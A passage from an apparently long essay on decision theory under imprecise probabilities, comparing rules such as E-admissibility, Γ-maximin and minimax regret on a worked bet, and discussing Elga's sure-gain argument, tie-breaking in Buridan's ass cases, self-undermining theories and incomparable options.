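A single probability can also fail to show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and another has never been tossed. One might give heads a probability of 1/2 for both, though only the first has been tested. A credal set can give heads a probability of exactly 1/2 for the tested coin and anything from 0 to 1 for the other. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference appears with new evidence, because one more toss should change the probability much more for the untested coin. This reply is weaker for an undecided sentence of arithmetic, because there may be no further evidence about it.

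The most cautious credal set contains every coherent weighting, so the probability of φ can be anything from 0 to 1. Inconclusive evidence never narrows this range. Suppose the agent hears testimony that is nine times as likely if φ is true as if φ is false. A committee member who gave φ a probability of 1/2 moves to 9/10, and one who gave it 1/10 moves to 1/2. But for every number from 0 to 1, some member ends up at that number, so the range stays the same. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Removing the members at exactly 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the others still fill the range between them. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of complete ignorance and thought that slightly narrower sets would be more useful. If the range is 0.01 to 0.99, for example, the same testimony raises the lower end to about 0.08.

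Narrower ranges can also come from partial knowledge. If an agent gives one undecided sentence a probability of 0.6 and another 0.7, but has no view on how they are related, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6.

### Six rules

The most obvious way to use a credal set is to prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that this rule ranks options only partially, so an agent that relies on the credal set alone may be unable to decide. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in such cases.

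Let E(x, p) be the expected utility of option x under a probability function p. Let low(x) be the lowest value of E(x, p) over the credal set, and high(x) the highest.

| Rule | The agent may take option x if |
|---|---|
| Interval dominance | high(x) ≥ low(y) for every option y |
| Maximality | for every option y, there is some p with E(x, p) ≥ E(y, p) |
| E-admissibility | there is some p with E(x, p) ≥ E(y, p) for every option y |
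| Γ-maximin | low(x) ≥ low(y) for every option y |
| Hurwicz | no option has a higher value of α·low + (1 − α)·high |
| Minimax regret | no option has a lower value of R, its highest expected regret |

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares all of these except the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret. He first discards any option if another does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. This removes none of the options in the three-option bet.

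Suppose the probability p of φ can be anything from 0 to 1. The expected utility then ranges from 0 to 10 for a and from 0 to 8 for b, and is always 3 for c. Interval dominance allows all three options because the highest expected utility of each is at least 3.

Maximality also allows all three. Option c beats a when p is low and beats b when p is high, so neither a nor b beats c under every probability function. But the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility allows an option only if it is best under at least one probability function. No value of p makes c best, so the rule allows only a and b.

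Γ-maximin (Γ is a traditional name for the credal set) compares only the options' lowest values, which are 0, 0 and 3, so it selects c. In this bet it works like the provable-minimum rule. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives weight α, between 0 and 1, to each option's lowest value and weight 1 − α to its highest. Option a scores 10(1 − α), b scores 8(1 − α) and c scores 3. The rule selects a if α is below 0.7 and c if α is above 0.7.

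Regret is the difference between what an option pays and the most the agent could have got had it known the truth. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, define the expected regret of an option under each probability function as the average of its regrets, weighted by their probabilities. In this bet, R is therefore the highest value over the credal set of

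p × (regret if φ is true) + (1 − p) × (regret if φ is false).

| Option | Regret if φ is true | Regret if φ is false | R, for p from 0 to 1 | R, for p from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| b | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| c | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6.2 |

With the full range, minimax regret selects c.

If the agent has reason to narrow the range to 0.4–0.6, the expected utility of a is between 4 and 6, and that of b is between 3.2 and 4.8. Option c still has a utility of 3, which is less than the lowest value for a or b, so every rule excludes it. Option b is still better than a if p is below 4/9, so the rules that can allow several options allow both a and b.

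| Rule | p from 0 to 1 | p from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | a, b, c | a, b |
| Maximality | a, b, c | a, b |
| E-admissibility | a, b | a, b |
| Γ-maximin | c | a |
| Hurwicz | a if α < 0.7, c if α > 0.7 | a |
| Minimax regret | c | a |

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that interval dominance never excludes a maximal option. Maximality and interval dominance give the same result for the bet but differ in his own example, where a coin's probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One option pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The first option has a higher expected utility at every probability in the range, so maximality excludes the second. Interval dominance keeps both because their ranges of expected utility, 1.12 to 2.8 and about 0.93 to 2.78, overlap. This is a good reason to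 prefer maximality, since the agent already knows that the first option is better whatever the right probability is.

### Tossing a coin between a and b

Option c is the only one sure to pay anything, but that seems a much weaker reason to choose it if the agent can choose at random. As before, choosing a with probability 4/9 and b with probability 5/9 has an expected payoff of 40/9 whether φ is true or false, so it beats c under every probability function in the set.

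If mixtures count as options, c is therefore no longer maximal. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when every mixture is available. In his coin example, Γ-maximin selects a safe option that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Choosing randomly between two of the other options, with chances of 20% and 80%, has an expected payoff of 2.4 either way, so he suggests that the safe option should perhaps not count as optimal.

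The choices made by the worst-case rules also change. Γ-maximin now selects the mixture of a and b worth 40/9, even when p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, because a alone could be worth as little as 4. With the full range for p, minimax regret selects the reverse mixture, which chooses a with probability 5/9 and b with probability 4/9. This lowers the highest expected regret from 7 to 40/9. As with exploration, the agent needs a truly random coin.

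Economists disagree about when randomizing protects against indefinite probabilities. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) distinguish randomizing after the uncertain fact is settled, which evens out the payoffs, from randomizing before, which does not. In their example, someone unfamiliar with both Athens and Beijing chooses at random between a bet on the temperature in Athens and a bet on the temperature in Beijing. Whichever bet she gets, she doesn't know the odds, and her payoff depends on two uncertain facts instead of one.

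This second complaint doesn't apply to the three-option bet, since a and b both depend on φ. And if φ is a sentence of arithmetic, the coin can't affect whether it is true, so the expected payoff is 40/9 whether φ is true or false. But after the toss, the agent holds an option it can't assess. If it has drawn a, the lowest expected utility of a is 0, and under Γ-maximin it should switch to c if it still can. An agent that follows Γ-maximin therefore benefits from the coin only if it sticks to the result. E-admissibility avoids this problem because it permits both a and b before and after the toss.

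### Rules that leave the choice open

E-admissibility excludes c but doesn't determine whether the agent should take a or b. The same problem arises in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), where maximality, interval dominance and E-admissibility can't give a single number for the value of information without an additional convention for selecting among the options they allow.

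A set of options is sometimes a good answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses interval dominance to decide when a language model should commit to an answer. It compares the candidates using the lowest and highest probability that several predictors give to each. If this rules out all but one candidate, the system commits to that one, and otherwise it presents all those that remain. This works because a person can then choose among them, whereas the agent in the bet has nobody else to make the choice.

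Defenders of credal sets reply that some options are incomparable given what the agent believes, and that the rule should reflect this. This is convincing as an account of the agent's beliefs, because if nothing the agent knows favours a over b, a rule that ranked them would add information the agent doesn't have. But the agent still has to choose one of them, even if the rule leaves them unranked.

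### Rules that look only at the worst case

Γ-maximin usually selects a single option, but it compares options only by their lowest expected utility. If the probability of φ lies between 0.29 and 0.99, the expected utility of option a lies between 2.9 and 9.9. Γ-maximin still selects c, because c's lowest expected utility is 3, which is slightly more than 2.9.

The choice can also change repeatedly as the agent's beliefs become more definite. With a range of 0 to 1, Γ-maximin selects c. If the range narrows to 0.3–0.6, it selects b, whose lowest value is 3.2, and if it narrows further to 0.4–0.6, it selects a. Troffaes points out that more definite beliefs lead to a smaller set of permitted options under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility. Γ-maximin lacks this property, but he thinks it is still appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution.

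Minimax regret does better when φ's probability is between 0.29 and 0.99, because it selects a. Its problem is that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the range is again 0 to 1, and there is a new option d that pays 12 if φ is true and loses 2 if φ is false. The highest possible regrets of a, b, c and d are now 8, 12, 9 and 10, so adding d makes the rule select a instead of c, even though it doesn't select d.

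If the agent has to turn down d before choosing among the rest, it may therefore plan to take a and then change its mind once d is gone. Halpern and Leung show that an agent never reverses its plan if it learns nothing new in the meantime and keeps comparing its options with the ones it has given up. This fits a logically omniscient agent quite well, since it learns nothing by thinking longer.

Another remedy gives less influence to probability functions the agent takes less seriously. Halpern (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, gives each function a weight that represents its significance. The agent multiplies each expected regret by the function's weight before finding the highest for each option. In the original bet, suppose the set contains only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 for φ, with weights of 1/2, 1 and 1/2. The highest weighted regrets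 are 4 for a, 5 for b and 6 for c, so the agent takes a. Without the weights it would take c.

Weighting the probabilities answers the objection that the rule ignores most of what the agent believes, but someone has to choose the weights. An agent that couldn't justify one probability for φ may find it no easier to justify an exact weight for each of many probabilities.

### Passing up a sure gain

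Elga's argument against credal sets uses two bets. Suppose the agent's probability for a sentence H ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise, and bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows it will be offered A and then B, and will learn nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

An agent with a single probability never rejects both bets, because A is worth taking if H is less than 60% likely and B is worth taking if H is more than 40% likely. But if the agent's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected gain from A lies between −$5 and $12.50, and that from B between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore make each bet optional when the agent considers it alone. The agent can permissibly reject A, then reject B, and end up with nothing when it could have had $5 by taking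 both. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational agent would do this.

One repair to the rules he considers is to have the agent bet as if H had the middle probability in its range, 45%. The agent would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. But if the evidence can't support an exact probability, it is strange that it should support an exact price. The Hurwicz rule with α = 1/2 gives the same price, so the objection applies to it too.

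Alternatively, the agent could narrow its range to 60–80% after rejecting A, which would lead it to accept B. Elga objects that the agent would be changing its opinion without new evidence. Under the same rule, somebody who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident that it was going to rain.

The agent could also keep its beliefs unchanged and plan to accept B if it rejects A. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. The possible payoffs of accepting B are the same whether she rejected A earlier or was never offered it, and the same is true of rejecting B. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B after rejecting A but leave it optional if she was never offered A.

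Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires an agent to have a single probability function. He allows that more than one function may be reasonable on the same evidence, so even if he is right, the agent may have no reason to adopt one weighting of the completions rather than another.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not defeat every rule for credal sets. It fails against Γ-maximin if the agent foresees its own later choices. If the agent accepts A, it will also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has a worst-case expected payoff of −$5. If it rejects A, it will also reject B, because B alone has a worst-case expected payoff of −$7.50. Its choice about A is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, so it accepts A. This is consistent with Elga's point about Sally, because an agent that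 already holds A faces different final payoffs when it considers B. Elga notes, however, that Γ-maximin sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and they defend rules that permit an agent to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems to prove too much. It also notes that a lack of good decision rules wouldn't show that credal sets misrepresent the agent's beliefs.

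The blog post *shady gambles* (2008) uses a coin toss to argue against refusing such favourable bets. Anyone who tosses a fair coin to decide between A and B has an expected gain of $2.50 whether or not H is true. But the coin helps only if both bets are on offer, so it doesn't show that somebody offered only A has to accept it.

A rule that lets an agent reject both bets is hard to defend if the agent knows about both in advance, because accepting both would leave it $5 better off whether or not H is true. The agent can avoid this loss without settling on a single probability if it applies its rule to whole plans instead of separate bets. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility then all exclude rejecting both bets, but still allow the agent to accept only A, only B or both. Elga objects that an agent that has rejected A has no reason to stick to its plan when it is offered B.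 This is a problem for Sally, who decides afresh each time, but not for an agent whose program makes it carry out the plan it chose at the start.

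## Is it rational to pick arbitrarily between tied options?

Even if an agent has a single probability for φ, its rule can allow more than one option. If it gives φ a probability of exactly 4/9 in the three-option bet, a and b are tied with an expected utility of 40/9, and maximising expected utility doesn't determine which to take.

The best-known puzzle about ties is Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan. A hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to prefer either bale, so it eats neither and starves. The theologian al-Ghazali had already described a man facing two equally appetising dates. According to *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne 2015), al-Ghazali concluded that there must be some capacity for distinguishing between two similar things.

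### A reason to take one of them

The argument that the ass must starve, if it is rational, has two premises:

1. A rational agent takes an option only if it has more reason to take it than to take any alternative.
2. The ass has no more reason to take the left bale than the right one, and no more reason to take the right bale than the left one.

Premise 1 leaves the ass with nothing it may do. It rules out taking either bale, and it also rules out taking neither, because the ass has far less reason to starve than to take either bale. A more sensible requirement is never to take an option when a better one is available. This rules out starving and allows the ass to take either bale, since both are optimal in Sen's sense.

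The ass has a good reason to take one of the bales, since eating is better than starving. It has no reason to take the left bale rather than the right, but it doesn't need such a reason to choose rationally.

In their 1977 article "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser say that people choose when they prefer one option to the others and pick when their preferences are symmetrical. One reason to think picking is possible is that it seems to happen all the time. In their standard example, a shopper who wants a can of soup takes one from a row of identical cans on a supermarket shelf. Champagne adds that rational animals would be at a severe disadvantage if they had not evolved some way to break such ties.

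### Are the options ever really tied?

Several philosophers have denied that a rational agent could face a real tie. Descartes thought that indifference shows a defect in knowledge, and that someone who always saw clearly what was true and good would never feel it. Leibniz held that small perceptions we don't notice always incline us toward one option.

Descartes's view fits the tie between a and b quite well, because that tie would disappear if the agent learned whether φ is true. But suppose somebody offers the agent two copies of option a on separate tickets. The agent's indifference now comes from what it knows, since it can prove that both tickets pay the same whether or not φ is true. Learning about φ would not break this tie.

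Champagne argues that looking for smaller differences between options does not eliminate ties. A shopper can compare the weights of two cans of soup to as many decimal places as she likes, but she will still face a tie once the weights match perfectly or she stops caring about the difference.

The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that something like visual prominence might explain why a person picks one option. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing. The objection is unconvincing because a cause need not be a reason. If sunlight falls on one of the bales in front of Buridan's ass, it may draw the ass to that side without making the hay there any better. Stone (2011) likewise holds in *The Concept of Picking* that when reasons don't single out an option, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. On this account, picking doesn't require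 a special power of the will, and a program can do it by taking the first tied option in its list.

### Ways of breaking a tie

An agent can break a tie by following a fixed order, using a random device, deferring to someone else, or relying on a judgement it can't give reasons for. Stone distinguishes picking from tossing a coin and from acting on a hunch.

A fixed order, such as alphabetical order, is the easiest method to program. Modal UDT tests its options in a fixed order. A fixed order also makes the agent predictable, which helps when others need to coordinate with it. For example, two people walking towards each other pass without trouble if both always keep right, but they get in each other's way half the time if each tosses a fair coin to choose a side.

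When the options concern people with equal claims, a random device is fairer than a fixed order, such as alphabetical, which would favour the same people every time. But fairness is then a reason to use the device. Randomizing can't replace picking altogether, because before tossing a coin the agent must decide which option goes with heads, and this is another tie. Tossing a second coin to settle it raises the same problem, so the agent eventually has to pick or follow a fixed order.

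Deferring to someone else can break the tie if that person has relevant knowledge or a preference that the agent cares about. If the other person is equally indifferent, they face the same tie. In *Decisions about Decisions* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that some strategies for simplifying decisions take effort in advance, some take little effort at any stage, and some pass the effort on to others.

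Judging is useful for people because they often know more than they can put into words. A manager may correctly sense that one of two apparently equal candidates is better. A logically omniscient agent, however, can use everything it knows. Its probabilities already reflect any information a hunch carries, so following a hunch to break a tie is just another way of picking.

### Why mixing tied options gains nothing

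Suppose options x₁, …, xₙ all have expected utility v. The agent uses a random device that selects option xᵢ with probability qᵢ, where the qᵢ sum to 1. Let p(ω) be the probability of a state of the world ω, and let u(xᵢ, ω) be the payoff of xᵢ in that state. If the device is independent of the state, the expected utility of using it is

Σ_ω p(ω) Σᵢ qᵢ u(xᵢ, ω) = Σᵢ qᵢ Σ_ω p(ω) u(xᵢ, ω) = Σᵢ qᵢ v = v.

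So every mixture of tied options is tied with them. At p = 4/9, tossing any coin, fair or weighted, to decide between a and b has an expected utility of 40/9. If the options are not tied, the mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of theirs, which can't be higher than that of the best option. An expected-utility maximizer therefore never gains by randomizing in a one-person choice, and randomizing is a mistake if using the device itself reduces utility.

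This need not hold for other decision theories. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is meant to allow for people who care about how an option's payoffs are spread. It values an option by starting with the worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious agent, this function might be the square of the probability.

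Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, applies this to two bets on a horse that has a 1/4 chance of winning. The first pays 4 if the horse wins and 2 if it loses. The second pays 1 if the horse wins and 3 if it loses. Both have an expected utility of 2.5. Their risk-weighted values are also equal:

- The bet on the horse is worth 2 + (1/4)² × 2 = 2.125.
- The bet against it is worth 1 + (3/4)² × 2 = 2.125.

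If a fair coin decides between them, the possible payoffs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The risk-weighted value is 1 + (7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)² = 2.03125. The cautious agent may take either bet but may not toss a coin to decide between them.

Doody considers this a serious problem for the theory. The coin toss has the same mean and variance as each bet, so it is hard to see what extra risk the agent is avoiding. A defender could correctly reply that the agent can just take one of the bets, but if the agent doesn't know in advance which one it will pick, picking looks the same to it as the coin toss.

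### An opponent who predicts the choice

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a penny. Suppose the agent wins 1 if the sides differ and loses 1 if they match.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows heads | −1 | 1 |
| Agent shows tails | 1 | −1 |

If the agent thinks the opponent is equally likely to show either side, heads and tails are tied with an expected payoff of 0. Suppose the agent breaks ties alphabetically and so always shows heads. An opponent who has read its program will show heads too, and the agent will lose 1 every round.

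Now suppose the agent shows heads with probability q. The opponent knows q but can't foresee each toss, so its best reply is to show the side the agent is more likely to show. The agent's expected payoff is then −|2q − 1|, which is −1 if the agent always shows the same side, −0.2 if it shows one side 60% of the time, and 0 if it uses a fair coin. Always showing heads and always showing tails are tied at −1, yet a mixture of the two is better than either.

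This is consistent with the proof. The proof assumed that the probabilities of the states stay the same whichever option or mixture the agent uses, but here the side the opponent shows depends on how the agent decides. The agent needs a source of randomness that the opponent can't predict, so a pseudorandom number generator in a program the opponent has read won't work.

### Deciding in time

In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) argues that an ass really can starve between two bales of hay, whether or not it is rational. His reason is that no physical mechanism can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuous input.

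Suppose one bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the ass starts at position x, from 0 to 1. Its position after time t is Aₜ(x). An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that Aₜ(x) is continuous in x, meaning that a small enough change in the starting position makes only a small change in the later position. Aₜ(x) therefore can't jump from 0 to 1 as x increases, so for some range of starting positions the ass is still between the bales at time t. This holds for every t, including a time long enough for the ass to starve.

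Telling Buridan's ass to go left if it can't decide doesn't solve the problem, because it then has to decide whether it can't decide, and the same argument applies to that decision. Random vibrations don't solve it either. They make it practically impossible to keep the ass undecided on purpose, but they can push it into indecision as easily as out of it.

Lamport does not expect anyone to find asses starved between two bales of hay, because the range of starting positions that lead to starvation may be extremely small. He considers it an open question whether such indecision causes real accidents at railway crossings, where a driver has only seconds to decide whether to cross. The problem certainly occurs in computers. A computer has to decide whether a signal from another device has arrived, and if the signal is changing at that moment, the circuit may produce an in-between voltage that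 some parts read as 0 and others as 1. It matters little which answer the computer settles on, as long as it settles on one. Engineers allow more time for the decision, because the probability that a well-designed circuit remains undecided falls exponentially with time.

Lamport's principle doesn't apply to a logically omniscient agent considered as a mathematical object. Such an agent can follow the rule "take a if p is at least 4/9, and otherwise take b". This rule jumps from b to a at p = 4/9, which Lamport's continuity assumption excludes. The agent's beliefs are also closed under logic, so it doesn't need time to reach a decision.

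A program that receives p one decimal digit at a time faces a related difficulty. Since 4/9 is 0.444…, a program that keeps reading 4s can never determine whether p is exactly 4/9 or only very close to it. It can stop after a fixed number of digits and pick, and if the first six digits are all 4, picking the wrong option lowers expected utility by at most 0.00001. This works because digits are discrete. If they come from measuring a continuous quantity, Lamport's principle applies to the measurement.

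### Choosing how to choose

An agent that does not yet know what decisions it will face can also ask which way of picking would serve it best. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, proposes this as a fairer test of decision theories than arguments like Elga's, which show that a rule does badly in one specially chosen series of decisions. A rule that does badly in one series may do well enough in others to compensate. Weighing good performance against bad requires a decision theory, so Pettigrew has each theory evaluate its own use.

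Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) develop the test in *Choosing How to Choose*. A picking strategy specifies which option to take in every decision problem the agent might face. The agent assigns a probability to facing each problem and values a strategy by the payoffs of the options the strategy picks. A theory undermines itself if it rejects every strategy that follows its own recommendations.

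Standard expected utility theory passes this test. A strategy's expected utility is the average of the expected utilities of its picks, weighted by how likely each problem is. Picking a best option in every problem makes each term as high as possible, so no other strategy can do better. When options are tied, the average is the same whichever one the strategy picks, even if it picks by tossing a coin. The theory therefore endorses every way of breaking ties. This result assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the state of the world, so it doesn't cover matching pennies against a predictor.

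Theories that allow the "Allais preferences" do worse. The economist Maurice Allais observed that many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Expected utility theory rules out holding both preferences.

In Pettigrew and colleagues' example, an investor may have to choose between two stocks. Safe pays £1 million whatever happens. Risky pays £5 million unless a certain company goes bust, in which case it pays nothing. The probability that the company goes bust is 1/11. The investor has an 11% chance of facing this choice, and otherwise she gets £1 million. She has to tell her stockbroker in advance which stock to buy.

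| Instruction | Choice offered, company goes bust (1%) | Choice offered, company survives (10%) | Choice not offered (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Safe | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| Buy Risky | £0 | £5 million | £1 million |

These are the prospects in the first of Allais's comparisons, so an investor with his preferences tells the broker to buy Safe. Yet she may prefer Risky if she faces the choice herself. Suppose she follows Buchak's theory, squaring the probabilities as in Doody's example, and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to £0, £1 million and £5 million. Safe is always worth 1. When she faces the choice, Risky is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she prefers it. In advance, the instruction to buy Risky is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so she prefers the instruction to buy Safe. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities prefers Risky both times.

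If her theory instead ranks Safe higher when she faces the choice, one can change the example so that she gets nothing when the choice isn't offered. The prospects are then those in Allais's other comparison, and she tells the broker to buy Risky. If she is indifferent between the two stocks, adding a small bonus to one of them restores the conflict.

Pettigrew and colleagues conclude that no self-undermining theory can be correct. Such a theory implies that it is impermissible to pick as the theory recommends. If the theory were correct, following it would be impermissible, but surely it can't be impermissible to follow the correct theory. They accept that following a correct theory might be unwise if it took too much effort or was likely to go wrong, but neither is true of the investor. Nor does she expect her desires to change, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before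 hearing the Sirens.

Limiting the theory to ordinary choices, and not applying it to choices between strategies, is a weak defence, because the instructions to the broker have the same payoffs and probabilities as an ordinary gamble. A better objection is that the example's probabilities were chosen to produce the conflict. The paper has only a partial answer. It tests Buchak's theory on many combinations of probabilities and attitudes to risk, with the two options' payoffs drawn at random from a wide range. In every case the theory preferred a strategy based on a slightly different attitude to risk. The paper gives no general proof, so a defender can still hold that some reasonable expectations about future decisions avoid the problem.

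The rules for credal sets give mixed results. Suppose the probability of φ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent is equally likely to face a choice between a and c or between b and c. Γ-maximin selects c in either case, for a payoff of 3. But a plan to take a in the first case and b in the second has an expected payoff of 5 if φ is true and 4 if it is false. An agent using Γ-maximin to choose a plan in advance would therefore prefer this plan to applying Γ-maximin in each case separately.

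E-admissibility does not undermine itself in this way, because it accepts any plan that is best under a single probability in the set, but it does limit how the agent may pick. It allows option c in each case on its own, since c is at least as good as a if p is at most 0.3, and at least as good as b if p is at least 0.625. No single p meets both conditions, so E-admissibility rules out a plan to take c in both cases. It also rules out a plan to toss a coin in both cases, because the toss would be best only at p = 0.3 in one case and only at p = 0.625 in the other. An expected-utility maximiser may toss a coin whenever options are tied, but an agent that follows E-admissibility can't always do so when its rule permits several options. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that one might doubt the value of coordinating choices when the agent will face only one of them.

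## What if the options are incomparable rather than tied?

A shopper who is indifferent between two cans of soup will prefer one if its price drops by a cent. Sen's Ashraf, by contrast, can save either the city of Nineveh or a thousand people elsewhere. Saving 1,001 people would be slightly better than saving 1,000, but if Ashraf couldn't rank the original two rescues, the extra life would hardly be enough to decide between them.

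### The small-improvement argument

This gives a test for whether two options are really tied. Let A+ be a slightly better version of A, for example A with an extra dollar.

1. The agent prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. It prefers A+ to A.
3. It does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If A and B were tied, A+ would be better than something exactly as good as B, so the agent would prefer A+ to B.

Two options are not tied if slightly improving one of them would not make it better than the other. *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone choosing between a career in law and a career in philosophy prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law would make her prefer law. But she hasn't settled how much of one thing she wants from a career she would give up for another, so even with the higher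 salary she may still prefer neither.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from a tie by its insensitivity to small changes. Without that insensitivity, the distinction would have no practical effect. Replacing all the ties with gaps in an agent that obeys expected utility theory would not make it easier to exploit.

The argument assumes transitivity, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Someone could instead reject transitivity and say that B is tied with both A and A+. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent in both cases, but she prefers three lumps to one. This pattern makes sense when the differences are too small to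 notice, but the lawyer does notice her raise.

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which this argument and two variants of it show that preferences are incomplete. They conclude that none of the three need reveal a problem for rational choice, and that if there is a problem, it arises when the preferences are complete.

The three-option bet can involve either a tie or a gap. If the probability of φ is exactly 4/9, options a and b are tied, and adding 0.1 to both of a's payoffs makes a better. Suppose instead that the agent's credal set contains every probability from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, the improved a is worth 4.1 and b is worth 4.8, but at 0.6, the improved a is worth 6.1 and b is worth 3.2, so the agent still can't rank them. Unlike Ashraf's gap, this one would disappear if the agent learned whether φ is true.

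### What is missing when neither option is better?

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory for incomplete preferences. Gustafsson retells an example of his in which a person is offered a cup of cocoa or a lottery between coffee and tea. She prefers the cocoa if coffee is very likely and the lottery if coffee is unlikely, but she need not switch at an exact probability. Suppose she has no preference when the probability of coffee is between 30% and 60%. Lowering it from 50% to 49% improves the lottery, but she still has no preference.

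Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this range. On one view, her preferences are incomplete, so there is no fact about which option she prefers, and the options are not tied. Both are then maximal in Sen's sense, and she may pick either.

Incomplete preferences don't always make a choice hard. *Hard Choices* (Jitendranath 2016) gives the example of John, who can't compare tea with coffee but prefers hot chocolate to both. If hot chocolate is available, he has an optimal option. When no option is optimal, maximality would justify deciding by a coin flip, which Jitendranath thinks takes practical reason outside the scope of rational agency. This seems too strict, since Buridan's ass can also rationally pick between two equally good bales.

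Chang thinks the options in such cases are comparable after all. Besides being better than, worse than or equally as good as another option, an option can be "on a par" with it, and the two can remain on a par after one is slightly improved. She holds that a person facing options on a par can commit herself to one of them and thereby give herself a reason to take it. Jitendranath objects that parity requires giving up transitivity. *Hard Choices Made Harder* distinguishes parity, a relation between the values of the options, from ambivalence, a state of the person choosing. An ambivalent agent may or may not believe that its options are on a par.

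The philosopher John Broome attributes these cases to vagueness. "Better than" would then have no sharp boundary, like "bald", and in the middle of the range it would be neither true nor false that the lottery is better than the cocoa. He relies on the principle that if it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.

Suppose there were a zone where neither the cocoa nor the lottery is better, with a vague boundary between it and the zone where the cocoa is better. At that boundary it would be false that the lottery is better but not false that the cocoa is better. By the principle, the cocoa would then be better there, so the boundary would not be vague. Broome concludes that if the edges are vague, the whole range is vague too. Other philosophers reject the principle. If Broome is right, a natural rule lets the agent take any option that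 is best under some acceptable way of making its preferences precise. This works like E-admissibility, with a set of utility functions in place of a set of probability functions.

Ignorance would leave the person much less freedom to choose either drink. Suppose there is an exact probability at which the drinks are equally good, but the person doesn't know what it is. An agent with a single probability function could calculate an expected utility for each drink and would have to choose the drink with the higher one. Near an exact balance, even a small improvement to one drink would matter. So ignorance explains the insensitivity to small improvements only if the agent's probabilities are also indefinite. Nor can a logically omniscient agent be ignorant because it has failed to work out what its values imply.

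### A dollar in one of two boxes

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raises a puzzle about how such an agent should choose under uncertainty. In one version, two closed boxes each contain a holiday voucher, one for skiing and one for the beach. The agent has no preference between the holidays, and an extra dollar with either would not change that. A fair coin toss determined which voucher went in which box, and somebody then added a dollar to the first box. The agent doesn't know how the coin landed.

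| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First box | skiing + $1 | beach + $1 |
| Second box | beach | skiing |

According to the argument from prospects, the agent should choose by comparing the chances each box gives. Both boxes give a 50% chance of skiing and a 50% chance of the beach, but the first also gives a dollar for certain. So the agent should take the first box.

The argument from states is that the agent has no preference between the actual contents of the boxes, however the coin landed, so it seems odd to require it to prefer one box. If the coin landed heads, the agent doesn't prefer skiing and a dollar to the beach, and if it landed tails, the agent doesn't prefer the beach and a dollar to skiing.

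We can test these arguments by representing the agent's incomplete preferences as a set of utility functions. Suppose the ski holiday is worth anywhere from $500 less to $500 more than the beach holiday across these functions. Whatever the difference, each box is equally likely to contain the better voucher, so the first box is worth exactly a dollar more on average. An agent that prefers an option when every utility function in its set ranks it higher will therefore choose the first box.

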